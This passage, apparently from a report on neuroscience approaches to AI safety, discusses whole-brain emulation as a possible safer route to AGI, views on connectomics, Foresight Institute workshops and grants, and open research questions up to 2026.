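Some people favour going all the way to emulation. In 2014 Nick Bostrom argued that emulations might be a safer route to AGI than the alternatives because people would find them easier to understand, they would have human motives, and the need for so much scanning and equipment would make their arrival easier to predict. Mineault and colleagues point out weaknesses in each reason. Emulations running much faster than people might be hard to understand, human motives include a desire for power, and early emulations could speed up work on later ones. Still, emulation would only need to be safer than other routes to AGI.

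Supporters were still discussing the idea in 2024, when Foresight Institute's *Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* included talks on connectomics and AI safety and on getting from foundation models of the brain to emulation. The roadmap cites another workshop that rated emulation as potentially the most useful neuroscience-based approach to AI safety, but also the least feasible.

Researchers probably can't emulate a brain without learning how its algorithms work, and someone could use that knowledge to build brain-like AI before the emulation was ready. People who fear emulation research see this as a reason to avoid it. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, Byrnes proposes finishing a human connectome before anyone understands the cortex. Emulation might then arrive at almost the same time as brain-like AI or, with great secrecy and luck, a few years before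 it.

Even then, emulation could take years more work. Engineers might have to convert a person's memories into a form that suits computer chips, or measure something the connectome leaves out. The emulated brain would also have to adjust to a new body. Byrnes therefore supports Eon Systems' plan to map brains but doubts that the company can turn the maps into emulations. Given the cost of a human connectome and the current pace of AI, emulations now look very unlikely to arrive before other advanced AI.

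### Funding and tests by late 2026

Sensory twins have attracted the most support, though mainly as neuroscience. The mouse twin's funders include IARPA, the US National Science Foundation, several US health institutes and the European Research Council (Stanford Medicine, 2025). Researchers have also tested brain tuning, but Gokce and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that the field "lacks a clear path forward" on how best to make models more brain-like.

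Funding specifically for safety is much scarcer. Foresight Institute's *Neurotechnology for Safe AI Grant* supports brain-inspired AI designs, interpretability tools borrowed from neuroscience, and datasets linking connectomics with AI safety. According to fundsforNGOs, the institute's wider 2026 programme had about $3 million a year for everything from AI security to longevity research, and most grants were between $10,000 and $100,000. The institute has funded seed work on measuring how neurons turn inputs into outputs, which could supply some of the physiology that connectomes leave out.

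Nobody seems to have trained an AI system on a reward function inferred from a brain, or used a map of the circuits behind a human social instinct to build that instinct into an AI. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), a workshop report, lists as open questions how to use neuroscience to develop better alignment strategies and how to design certifiably safe robots.
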